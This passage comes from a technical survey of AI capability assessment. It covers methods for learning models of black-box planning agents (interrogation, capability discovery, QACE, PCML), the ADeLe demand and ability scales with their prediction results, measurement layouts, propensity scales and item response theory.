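| Barman (mixing drinks) | 2,822 | 357 |
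| Freecell (a card game) | 2,000 | 535 |

In Rovers, the 370 queries were enough to identify the right model from more than 10^600 possibilities. Most queries took a few milliseconds to generate, but Freecell queries took over two seconds each.

The comparison method, FAMA, learns from recorded behaviour and doesn't choose its own tests. The researchers gave it random sequences of three actions. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy then kept fluctuating, so an evaluator would not have known when to stop. In Freecell and Barman it ran out of memory.

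The interrogation algorithm also learned correct models of two puzzle games that show their states as images, after the researchers wrote a program to recognise each predicate in a picture. One of these games, Doors, has only 40 places but took 252 queries, so the number of places only roughly predicts the number of queries needed.

All ten competition agents were planning models of the assumed kind, hidden from the algorithm. The results therefore show that the algorithm finds such a model efficiently when one exists. They provide no evidence on whether an agent built another way, such as one based on a language model, has a model that a user's vocabulary can express.

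### Discovering capabilities from state changes

The interrogation algorithm starts with a list of action names, but the user of a game-playing agent isn't given a list of capabilities such as "defeat Ganon". So the method in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* has to find the capabilities as well as describe them.

The method first gives the agent random tasks and records every state the agent passes through. It then translates these states into the user's vocabulary. This vocabulary leaves out some details, such as which way Link is facing, so many keystrokes don't change the description, and the method deletes the repeats. Each remaining change from one description to the next becomes a candidate capability, and the predicates that changed become its initial list of effects. The method then replaces the names of particular objects with blanks and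 merges the candidates that match.

These first descriptions are incomplete. For example, if a capability unlocks a door that was already unlocked, the records show no change. The method fills the gaps with the interrogation algorithm, but it can't use the usual form of query because the agent can't interpret labels such as "c4". Instead, it converts each query into a series of waypoints (concrete game states) and asks the agent to get from each one to the next.

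For example, to find out whether the monster Ganon has to be alive for c4, it starts the game with Link beside a live Ganon and asks the agent to reach the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, which rules out the candidate in which Ganon must already be dead.

The paper's theorems apply to deterministic agents that can observe the full state of their environment. They also require local connectivity, which means that if two concrete states have the same description, some sequence of actions leads from each to the other. Leaving out Link's direction doesn't violate this condition, because he can turn round. The hospital robot would violate it if the vocabulary recorded only its location, because a robot in the lift with an empty battery can't get to the state of being in the lift with a full one, although both states have the same description.

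If these conditions hold and the vocabulary is adequate, the learned model has four properties. It accounts for every change in the recorded behaviour. It is also "maximally consistent", meaning that any further precondition or effect would conflict with something that an agent with the same recorded behaviour could do. Its capabilities are realizable in the sense given earlier. If every capability has some chance of appearing in the records, the probability of discovering all of them approaches 1 as the number of records grows.

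The last result does not establish how many records a real assessment needs, and a finite set of records can miss a rare capability as easily as a rare failure.

The formal definition of "realizable" is also weaker than a user might assume. It requires only that some sequence of keystrokes produces the outcome, not that the agent would choose that sequence. This makes little difference for an agent that searches through every possibility, but an agent that follows a fixed policy may never find the sequence.

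The researchers tested both types of agent in four simple video games but did not compare their method with any other. The number of queries rose with the size of the game's grid. In almost all cases, the policy-following agents required more queries than the searching agents, because the waypoints often didn't fit the routes the agents would take under their policies.

### The user study

The same researchers recruited 108 people online to test whether descriptions of capabilities are easier to use than descriptions of keystrokes. Half read about the Zelda-playing agent's keystrokes and half about six of its learned capabilities. Everyone then saw five pairs of game images and, for each pair, was asked to choose from five options the sequence that would lead from the first image to the second. The analysis covers the 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group who passed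 an attention check.

The capability group answered all five questions faster, by a statistically significant margin, and got more answers right. Its members also understood most of the descriptions. When they matched each of the six capabilities to a short summary, everyone chose correctly for four, including "defeat Ganon", but 16% mistook "pick key" for "break key" and 9% mistook "go next to door" for "go next to wall".

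Part of the advantage probably comes from length, since a route takes many keystrokes but only a few capabilities. Participants were also told what the agent could do and asked to plan with it. They didn't have to predict whether the agent would succeed at an unfamiliar task, which a user of the hospital robot has to do.

### Outcomes with probabilities

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, extended the querying approach to agents whose attempts can have several outcomes, such as a robot that sometimes drops things. Their algorithm, QACE, again assumes that the agent reveals the names of its capabilities.

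One example is a café robot that can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. An attempt succeeds 70% of the time, drains the battery 20% of the time, and changes nothing the other 10% of the time.

From this, a user can calculate the robot's chance of eventually picking up the item before the battery dies, even though no test measured it. When an attempt changes nothing, the preconditions are still true and the robot can try again, so the chance is 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. This assumes that the odds depend only on what the vocabulary describes. If nothing changed because the item is stuck to the table, trying again won't help.

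A fixed sequence of steps isn't enough to query such an agent, because the right next step depends on what happened in the last one. Each QACE query therefore specifies a starting state, a set of if-then instructions, a stopping condition, a limit on the number of steps, and a number of attempts. For example, the robot might have to pick up an item if its arm is empty, carry it to the dishwasher, and put it in. QACE first works out which outcomes are possible, then estimates the probability of each from how often it occurred.

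Verma and colleagues define two standards for the first stage. A model is sound if the agent can produce every change the model allows, and complete if the model allows every change the agent can produce. They prove that the model is sound if the evaluator's predicates are a subset of those in which the agent's true model can be written, and complete if the two sets are the same.

The estimated probabilities converge to the true values as the number of attempts per query goes to infinity, provided that there is at least one state in which the evaluator can recognise each outcome. For example, if cleaning up a cup either leaves the table wet or has no effect, the two outcomes look the same on a table that is already wet, but the evaluator can tell them apart on a dry one.

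The experiments used only five attempts per query. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 59% chance of not appearing in five attempts. Other queries will often try the same capability and may reveal the outcome, but the algorithm can include it only after it has occurred. If the hospital robot drops one box in a thousand, the learned model may well leave out that outcome, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the robot never drops boxes.

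The researchers tested QACE on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a warehouse robot and a system that controls lifts. They measured accuracy by the variational distance, which is the average difference between the true and predicted probabilities over a set D of test transitions:

δ = (1/|D|) · Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c)|

Here s is the state before the agent uses capability c, and s′ is the state after it. The distance was close to zero for all five agents. QACE learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems had more objects, so the models carried over to larger cases of the same kind. But the distance is insensitive to rare outcomes, since leaving out an outcome with a probability of 0.1% hardly changes the average.

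The researchers compared QACE with GLIB, which explores by giving the agent goals far from its starting state. Both methods could run on four of the agents, and QACE was faster on three of them. On all four, it needed at most 4% of the samples that the stronger version of GLIB took to reach its best accuracy. GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot, which has only two capabilities, one of them with a single possible outcome.

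### Pessimistic and optimistic models

QACE still needs the names of the capabilities in advance, and its preconditions can't contain "or". Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, remove both restrictions with an algorithm called PCML. PCML is meant for systems that try to achieve a high-level objective they are given, including agents built on language models and on models that also process images.

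PCML identifies a capability by its intent, which is what the agent is trying to make true. For example, a robot's intent might be to clean a room. If it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or already at the charger, it has a 50% chance of cleaning the room and running down its battery, a 25% chance of cleaning the room and ending up at the charger, and a 25% chance of running down the battery without cleaning anything. The robot then cleans the room 75% of the time, but it also drains its battery 75% of the time, which a test that scored only the cleaning would not measure.

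The algorithm starts with random moves in the simulator to discover some capabilities. It then records what happens each time the agent pursues an intent, and groups the states from which it has seen the same set of outcomes. It builds two models from these groups. In the pessimistic model, a group's outcomes apply only in the states where the algorithm has seen them. In the optimistic model, they also apply in every state the algorithm hasn't tried.

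The two models differ where data are lacking, so PCML looks for tests on which they predict very different results. It finds them with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of choices and concentrates on the promising ones. After each test, PCML updates both models. It stops when its time runs out or when a set number of tests in a row have produced nothing new.

Bramblett and colleagues call a model complete relative to a set of transitions if it allows every transition in the set, and sound if it allows no others. A model should be complete relative to the recorded data, but to generalise it must also predict transitions that nobody has recorded, so they want soundness only relative to everything the agent could really do. They report proofs of soundness, completeness and convergence, and experiments in which the method revealed surprising gaps in what agents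 could do.

PCML returns the pessimistic model, which is the cautious choice. This model still generalises within each cell the algorithm has tried, but it gives users no prediction for tasks that start in an untried cell. The optimistic model would give a prediction for those tasks, but it would be based on a guess.

Grouping states by their observed outcomes also takes a lot of data when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent has the same 20% failure rate in two situations and tries each five times. There is a 44% chance that it fails at least once in one situation and never in the other, in which case the algorithm assigns them to different groups. More attempts would correct this mistake but leave fewer for situations the agent hasn't tried.

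### Reassessment after an update

Updating an agent can make a learned model of it wrong, but the update often changes only part of what the agent does. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) proposes starting from the old model and a few observations of the updated agent.

One example is a planetary rover that used to collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it collects them only when the battery is completely full. Mission planners who don't know this will plan to collect too many samples. If they ask the rover, in a simulator, to collect a sample at half charge, it completes zero steps, which contradicts the old model.

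The difficulty is knowing which questions to ask. New abilities are easier to spot than lost ones, because the observations may show the agent doing something the old model rules out. A lost ability leaves no such evidence. If a rover never collects a sample at half charge, it may be unable to, or it may have had no reason to try.

The method can detect a lost capability if the agent has a mode in which it always takes the shortest plan. If the old model contains a one-step route to some state but the agent takes three steps to get there, the one-step route has probably disappeared. The method marks the parts of the model that such evidence puts in doubt and queries the agent only about those.

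In experiments on simulated planning agents, this took much less work than learning the model again, and the work increased in proportion to how much the agent had changed. The experiments assumed that the agent was deterministic, that it could observe everything relevant, and that the old vocabulary still fitted. It is reasonable to expect optimal planning from a classical planner, but a language-model agent has no setting that guarantees the shortest plan. The method could therefore miss abilities that such an agent loses in an update, which are often the ones its users most need to know about.

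### Assumptions that remain

Later methods drop several of the restrictions of the first one, though not always all at once:

| Assumption | Interrogation | Capability discovery | QACE | PCML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The names of actions or capabilities are known | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same attempt always has the same outcome | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions contain no "or" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

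All four methods assume that the user supplies a vocabulary with working definitions. These definitions can be wrong. For example, the capability-discovery paper considers defining "block a is on block b" to mean that a has the same horizontal position as b and is higher, which would also be true if a were hanging in the air above b. A vocabulary may also lack an important predicate, and some tasks can't be expressed in it at all.

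The method also requires full observability. The simulator reports the complete state, and the predicates are evaluated on it without error. A hospital robot's cameras, by contrast, don't show whether someone is waiting behind a door. The researchers list handling partial observability as future work.

The agent also has to stay the same throughout the assessment. Differential assessment covers an agent that changed between two assessments, but not one that learns from the queries, as an agent that keeps notes on its own failures might.

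Access to a simulator may be the hardest requirement for an outside evaluator to meet. PCML has to be able to return the simulator to any state it has already visited. That is easy in a video game, but an agent can't undo sending an email or filing a form on a live website. Verma and colleagues note that QACE can work without a simulator where mistakes are harmless, but they leave open when it is safe to query an agent in the real world. A model learned in a simulator describes how the agent behaves in that simulator. If the simulated lift never breaks down, querying the robot there can't show how it would respond to a real breakdown.

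## Scales of task demand and profiles of ability

An evaluator who has neither a simulator nor a vocabulary from the user can still describe tasks by what they demand. ADeLe, the method mentioned earlier, uses one ready-made vocabulary of 18 dimensions for all tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a task requires, which gives the task's demand profile. They then run a language model on thousands of rated tasks to find the levels of demand it can meet, which gives its ability profile. Because both profiles use the same scales, an evaluator can compare a model's abilities with the demands of a task that nobody has given it.

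### The 18 scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday knowledge; natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities |
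| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Each scale has a rubric that describes the demand, defines levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each level. The top level covers everything at 5 or above, and later versions can divide it further. On the attention scale, naming the colour of the only object on a page is level 0. Finding who is wearing glasses in a formal photograph of ten graduates is level 2, and doing the same with 15 people milling about at a barbecue is level 3. Following two players through a whole basketball game is level 5+.

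The rubrics are meant to keep the scales separate. Technical jargon doesn't raise a task's comprehension level, because it counts towards the knowledge scale. A multiple-choice question generally demands only level 1 in verbal expression, however long and complex the options are, because the model only has to pick one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, give the example of a well-known psychological test in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

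The extraneous scales cover features that make a task harder or easier without changing the thinking it requires. Atypicality runs from common to unique tasks, and a model may solve a common one because it saw something similar in training. Volume is the amount of work. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one but don't demand more quantitative ability.

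The researchers also score each instance for unguessability, on a scale from 0 to 100. An open-ended question whose answer nobody could guess scores 100, and a question with four equally plausible options would score about 75. Unguessability has no matching ability because it isn't a demand that a model can meet. Each instance therefore has 19 numbers, 18 for demands and one for unguessability.

Zhou and colleagues relate the levels to the human population. Roughly, a task is at level l if a sample of 10^l people has a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. Taken literally, this means only about three people in 1,000 could do a level 3 task, but far more than that could find the glasses at the barbecue. So it is safer to treat the levels as a ranking than as a measurement whose steps mean the same thing on every scale.

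### Annotation by a language model

Rating thousands of instances by hand would take too long, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each rating, GPT-4o received one rubric and one instance, reasoned step by step and returned a whole number from 0 to 5. The full battery contains 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law-school admission questions, medical calculations, chemistry, olympiad mathematics and puzzles about dates. Rating each instance on 18 scales produced 289,944 ratings.

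People checked 900 of GPT-4o's ratings, about 50 for each scale. They first rated separately and then reached a consensus using the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements over several rounds. The researchers measured agreement with the rWG index, which is 1 if raters agree exactly and about 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ones would. Agreement was 0.83 among the human raters before they reached a consensus, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus. Agreement was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences (0.75) and highest for verbal expression and knowledge of natural sciences (0.94).

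In the few cases where GPT-4o and the consensus differed by two levels or more, GPT-4o always gave the higher rating. For example, people rated a question about the results of fertilisation at 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it at 4 and then answered it correctly. GPT-4o's ratings were also fairly consistent. When the researchers shuffled the options of 200 multiple-choice questions and asked it to rate them again, the new ratings agreed with the old ones at 0.92.

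GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, so its ratings might have reflected which tasks were hard for that model in particular. The researchers repeated the annotation with DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed slightly less well with people's (0.83) than GPT-4o's did, but they predicted success almost equally well, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model.

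### From scores to an ability level

In the terms used earlier, each demand profile defines a cell. Eighteen scales with six levels each make about 100 trillion cells, so a battery of 16,108 instances leaves nearly all of them empty. The researchers therefore look at one scale at a time.

For each scale and level, they keep only the instances in which no other demand exceeds that level. For example, to test how well a model identifies relevant information at level 2, they keep a question about population whose other demands are all 2 or lower. They leave out a medical question that also requires level 5 knowledge, because a model that failed it might have lacked the knowledge.

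They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve, which they call a characteristic curve:

p(l) = 1 / (1 + exp(k · (l − a)))

Here l is the level of demand and p(l) is the chance of success. The model succeeds half the time at level a, and k sets how steeply success falls around that point. If the curve is steep, the scale separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't, but if it is flat, factors other than this demand determine most of the results.

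The model's ability on a scale is essentially a, the level at which it succeeds on half the tasks. A model with an ability of 4 therefore can't be relied on for level 4 tasks. Its success rate reaches 95% at level a − 2.94/k, which for an ability of 4 is about level 3 if k is 3 and about level 1 if k is 1. So two models with the same ability can differ a lot in which tasks a hospital could safely give them, and the ability profile doesn't show this difference.

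The researchers define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. This area is close to a when the model does well at level 0, but can differ from it for weak models. For example, if a is 1 and k is 0.5, the area is about 1.9, even though the model fails half the time at level 1.

The fit also assumes that success is zero on tasks at level 20, which nobody has tested. The researchers add this as an imaginary point and give it half the total weight, which mostly rules out very flat curves. The battery has no tasks above level 5+, while the charts of ability run to 8, so any ability estimate above 5 depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

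Running the whole battery on a large model can take thousands of hours on specialised chips. A reduced version, ADeLe-Light, removes instances whose demands closely resemble those of others. It has 6,179 instances and produced ability profiles similar to those from the full battery.

### Comparing abilities with demands

The preprint illustrates the comparison with an invented system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds three of the demands, but its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4. Zhou and colleagues predict that it will fail because of this shortfall. The comparison also suggests that a system with more of that ability, or a version of the task that demands less of it, would change the result.

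This simple rule treats each ability as either sufficient or insufficient. But abilities are 50% points, so the comparison should really give probabilities. Zhou and colleagues test a formula that does this without any training. For each scale it subtracts the demand from the ability and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). In the example, this gives:

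| Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance of success on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

It is difficult to know how to combine the four numbers. If the system needs every ability and they fail independently, its chance of success is their product, 0.07. If only the weakest ability matters, the chance is 0.12. The geometric mean is 0.52 and the ordinary average is 0.67. The same two profiles can therefore support a confident prediction of failure, roughly even odds or a cautious prediction of success, depending on how much one ability can make up for another.

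The researchers use a generalised mean, which covers several of these options:

S = [(1/n) · Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r]^(1/r)

A strongly negative r makes S depend mostly on the weakest ability, r = 1 gives the ordinary average, and the geometric mean is the limit as r approaches 0. The full formula also has a term for guessing. Of the three reported settings, r = 0.25 best separated successes from failures. In the four-ability example, that setting gives 0.57. With all 19 terms, one serious shortfall has even less effect. If one term is 0.12 and the other 18 are 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.85.

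An assessor, a model that predicts another model's success, can learn from past results how to combine the demands. An assessor for GPT-4o is trained on the 16,108 instances, each with its 19 numbers and a record of whether GPT-4o got it right. The researchers' main assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts instances with a series of questions, such as whether the demand for formal knowledge is above 3, and the forest averages the trees' estimates.

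The forest can learn that a shortfall in one ability usually causes failure while a shortfall in another hardly matters. It can also learn that two moderate demands are harder together than either is alone, or that a model often guesses correctly when there are few options. Training took four seconds on a laptop processor. However, the forest's predictions are less transparent, because no single calculation shows the user which ability fell short.

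### How well the predictions work

The 15 models were OpenAI's models, Meta's LLaMA models, and smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Their success rates on the battery ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1.

The researchers tested the assessors in three settings. In the in-distribution setting, the assessors predicted results on new instances of tasks that were in their training data. In the new-task setting, the researchers held whole tasks out of the training data, and in the new-benchmark setting they held out whole benchmarks. Only the last two settings resemble the problem of predicting results on an unseen task.

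They measured discrimination with the AUROC, which is the probability that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Basis of the prediction | Within distribution | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
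| All 19 measures, random forest | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All 19 measures, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Six most informative measures | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| General difficulty and Bloom's taxonomy | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

Two captions in the supplement reverse the forest's figures for new tasks and new benchmarks, but the other tables match the order given here. The untrained formula with r = 0.25 scored 0.757 on the full battery, so training accounts for a good part of the assessor's success. Logistic regression, which multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results, scored between the formula and the assessor.

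The rating of general difficulty is a useful baseline for the method. GPT-4o simply rated how difficult each question was from 1 to 5. Within the distribution, the 19 measures beat that single rating by 0.109. On new benchmarks the margin falls to 0.048, and the margin over the best of the other combinations, which scored 0.711, is smaller still. Detailed scales still help with unfamiliar benchmarks, but much less than the results within the distribution suggest.

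Six measures did nearly as well as all 19 on new benchmarks: unguessability and the demands for formal knowledge, abstraction, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and knowing what one doesn't know. When the researchers added measures in order of importance, out-of-distribution predictions stopped improving after about eight, possibly because the assessor was learning peculiarities of its training benchmarks. The most informative measures also differed between model families, which is a reason to keep the others.

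Users also need the assessor to be calibrated. If it gives each of 1,000 tasks an 80% chance of success, the model should succeed on about 800. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates when predictions are grouped by their stated probability. The forest's error was 0.024 (about two percentage points) on new tasks and 0.038 (about four) on new benchmarks.

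A well-calibrated assessor can still make uninformative individual predictions. An assessor that always predicted the model's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.5. On a new benchmark, the forest ranks a random failure above a random success about a quarter of the time. A company could therefore use it with some confidence to estimate how many of next month's tasks a model will get right, but with much less confidence to decide which ones to check.

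The researchers also compared their assessor with two that read the question directly and use no rubrics. One used GloVe embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on how people use them. The other was a LLaMA model fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the text, and one fine-tuning run took 300 hours on a specialised chip. The demand-based assessor was almost perfectly calibrated on data from the same distribution as its training data, while both alternatives were noticeably worse. The preprint reports that the demand-based assessor also gave better estimates overall, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

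Most of the demand-based assessor's advantage over fine-tuning seems to be in calibration. According to *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the preprint's co-authors, its calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.075 for fine-tuned LLaMA, but the gain in AUROC was marginal. The fine-tuned assessor also made extreme predictions more often. It gave GPT-4o at least a 90% chance of success on 8,040 of the 16,108 instances, compared with 5,615 for the demand-based assessor. An evaluator who only wants to rank tasks by risk might do about as well with fine-tuning, but one who will act on the predicted probabilities has a clear reason to prefer the demand-based assessor.

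Microsoft, whose researchers worked on ADeLe, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC rather than its accuracy. The AUROC was 0.881 within the distribution and lower on new tasks and new benchmarks. Accuracy would also be a poor measure for a strong model, because predicting that o1 would succeed every time would be right on 84% of the battery.

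Even so, the alternative to an assessor is often a person's guess, and people are bad at predicting whether an AI system will succeed. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. They also cite evidence that human predictions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

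The AUROC was lower for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than for several others. This difference matters for newer systems, but averages over all 15 models don't show it. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was between 0.67 and 0.71 for the six reasoning models, and between 0.77 and 0.81 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the four larger LLaMA models. The strongest of the 15 models, o1, had the lowest AUROC of these twelve.

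Several things could explain the gap. A model that rarely fails leaves fewer failures to learn from, and the researchers note that reasoning models usually run with more randomness in their answers. A low success rate on the remaining questions may also depend on features the rubrics don't describe, such as faulty answer keys.

All 15 models were already in the 2025 preprint, so none is a 2026 frontier model. Microsoft's summary also describes GPT-5, a 2025 model, as better than standard models at logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no figures. Neither the supplement nor the summary reports a test of ADeLe on a 2026 frontier model. Such a test would probably also need harder instances to keep the model below the battery's ceiling.

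The existing profiles do show how abilities differ between kinds of model. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models gained most on logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction, and also, to the researchers' surprise, on modelling other minds. In both the LLaMA and the R1-derived families, nearly every ability improved less from the second-largest model to the largest than it had with earlier increases in size.

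### What benchmarks demand

The same rubrics can describe a benchmark before any model is tested on it. Zhou and colleagues use them to check for sensitivity, which means that the benchmark's instances cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and specificity, which means that they demand little else. Many popular benchmarks lack one or both. An assessor given only a question's atypicality, volume and unguessability can predict a good deal about success, which suggests that these extraneous features affect many benchmark scores.

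The researchers used the scales to examine the argument over whether language models can reason. They profiled benchmarks that people had cited as evidence on either side:

| Benchmark | Typical level of reasoning demand | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | Around 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Low | Few |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 2 to 3 | Formal knowledge |
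| GPQA (expert science questions) | Around 3 | Specialised knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed tasks) | 3 to 4 | Volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad mathematics) | Mostly 4 | Formal knowledge, volume |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Formal knowledge, volume, atypicality |

A model can therefore score near-perfectly on GSM8K and poorly on USAMO 2025. One R1-derived model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored nearly 100% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the hard half. The hard half has more problems at reasoning level 4, which is about where this model's success rate falls fastest. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* summarizes the finding by saying that AI can reason, but only to a point.

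A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily demand more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is the more difficult subset of GPQA, but it demands slightly less reasoning than the full set. Its extra difficulty comes mainly from the knowledge it requires. A company that used GPQA Diamond scores to choose a model for planning would be relying largely on a test of scientific expertise.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper, tested models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models' success collapsed beyond a certain number of discs, and *The Illusion of Thinking* took this as evidence against genuine reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume, because they found that larger puzzles mostly had more volume while their reasoning demands stayed at middling levels. Ten discs require 1,023 moves under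 the same rules as three, so small error rates add up, as in any long task.

This explanation is plausible, but profiles alone can't establish it. Harder problems tend to be longer, stranger and more abstract all at once, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to write instances with high reasoning demands and low demands elsewhere. Measuring how much of a drop comes from volume would require varying volume while holding the other demands steady. The cause may make little practical difference to a user with a long job, since the model fails either way.

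### Measurement layouts

Measurement layouts, a predecessor of ADeLe, relied on experts instead of general rubrics. Burden, who argued for reporting capabilities rather than raw scores, developed them with colleagues. An expert writes down which abilities a set of tasks requires and how they combine to produce success or failure, then annotates each test instance with its demands. The evaluator estimates the system's abilities from its results using Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values and updates their probabilities after each result.

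Suppose a robot's memory ability is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and its chance of success is σ(ability − demand). It passes a test with a demand of 2. The probabilities of the three abilities become 18%, 33% and 49%, because a robot with a better memory was more likely to pass. By averaging over the three abilities with these new probabilities, the evaluator can predict a 35% chance of success on a test with a demand of 3, up from 30% before the first test.

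The small change is a useful feature of the method because one pass is little evidence. An ability profile, by contrast, gives a single number for each scale whether it comes from 13 instances or 4,000. An expert can also state directly that one ability can't compensate for another, which mattered a great deal in the four-ability example. But each new kind of task may need a new model and new annotations, and according to the preprint, this need for experts keeps the approach from scaling up.

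Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators could combine ADeLe's ability levels and demand ratings in a model like Burden's, instead of training a separate assessor for each system. Both methods differ from factor analysis, which extracts abilities from the scores of many models and leaves people to interpret them afterwards. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's results, so it doesn't change when evaluators add or remove other models.

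### Propensities

Whether a system succeeds can also depend on its propensities, such as how cautious it is or how readily it asks for help. The preprint suggested that evaluators could add scales for these, and an extension in February 2026 moved in this direction. Propensities need a different curve from abilities, because more of a propensity is not always better. Extra logical ability does no harm on an easy task, but a hospital robot with too little caution may hand a drug to the wrong person, and one with too much may stop for confirmation so often that an emergency drug arrives late.

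The task therefore has to specify a range instead of a minimum. Suppose a delivery goes best with a level of caution between 2 and 4. One way to express this is to multiply two logistic curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper:

P(success) = σ(3 · (c − 2)) · σ(3 · (4 − c))

where c is the robot's caution and 3 is an arbitrary steepness. The chance of success is about 91% at a caution of 3, and about 5% at either 1 or 5.

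An evaluator can't rank systems by a trait such as caution as an ability profile ranks them by logic or knowledge. The acceptable range also changes with the task. Delivering a controlled painkiller might call for a caution level between 4 and 5, and an emergency delivery for one between 1 and 2. A robot with a fixed level of 3 would fall outside both ranges, and adjusting it to suit one delivery better would make it less suitable for the other.

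## Ability scores extracted from test results

ADeLe's rubrics define the scales before any model takes a test. Psychologists often collect scores first instead, then use them to estimate how able each person is and how hard each question is. They call this ability latent because nobody can observe it directly. AI evaluators have adopted the technique, and some of the most widely quoted numbers in the field come from it.

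### The item response model

Item response theory (IRT) gives the probability that a system succeeds on a test item as

P(success) = σ(a · (θ − b))

Here σ is again the logistic function, θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a system has a 50% chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals the system's ability. Discrimination determines how fast that chance changes around this point. A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3. An item with a faulty answer key may have a discrimination near zero, because able systems do no better on it than weak ones.

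ADeLe's characteristic curves have the same shape, but their difficulty values come from a rubric. With IRT, the evaluator starts with only a table of passes and failures, and a computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the table most probable. The estimated abilities and difficulties therefore depend on each other, since an item counts as hard if able systems fail it and a system counts as able if it passes hard items. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so analysts set the scale's zero by convention.

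Ability scores let an evaluator compare systems that took different tests. Suppose model A scored 80% on an easy benchmark and model B scored 40% on a hard one, and treat each benchmark as a single item with a discrimination of 1. A third model scored 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one, which puts their difficulties about three units apart. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, A's ability is 1.4 and B's is 2.6, so B is the stronger model even though its score is half as high.

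### Many benchmarks, few numbers

In late 2025, Epoch AI applied IRT to a set of models and benchmarks to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Anthropic has its own version. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR used that version to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An index suits questions like this one, about general progress rather than a particular task.

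Factor analysis is an older way to compress scores, and researchers use it to find out how many numbers they need. It starts from correlations. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, a shared ability, or factor, may explain both results. With a single factor, the correlation between benchmarks i and j is

corr(i, j) = λᵢ · λⱼ

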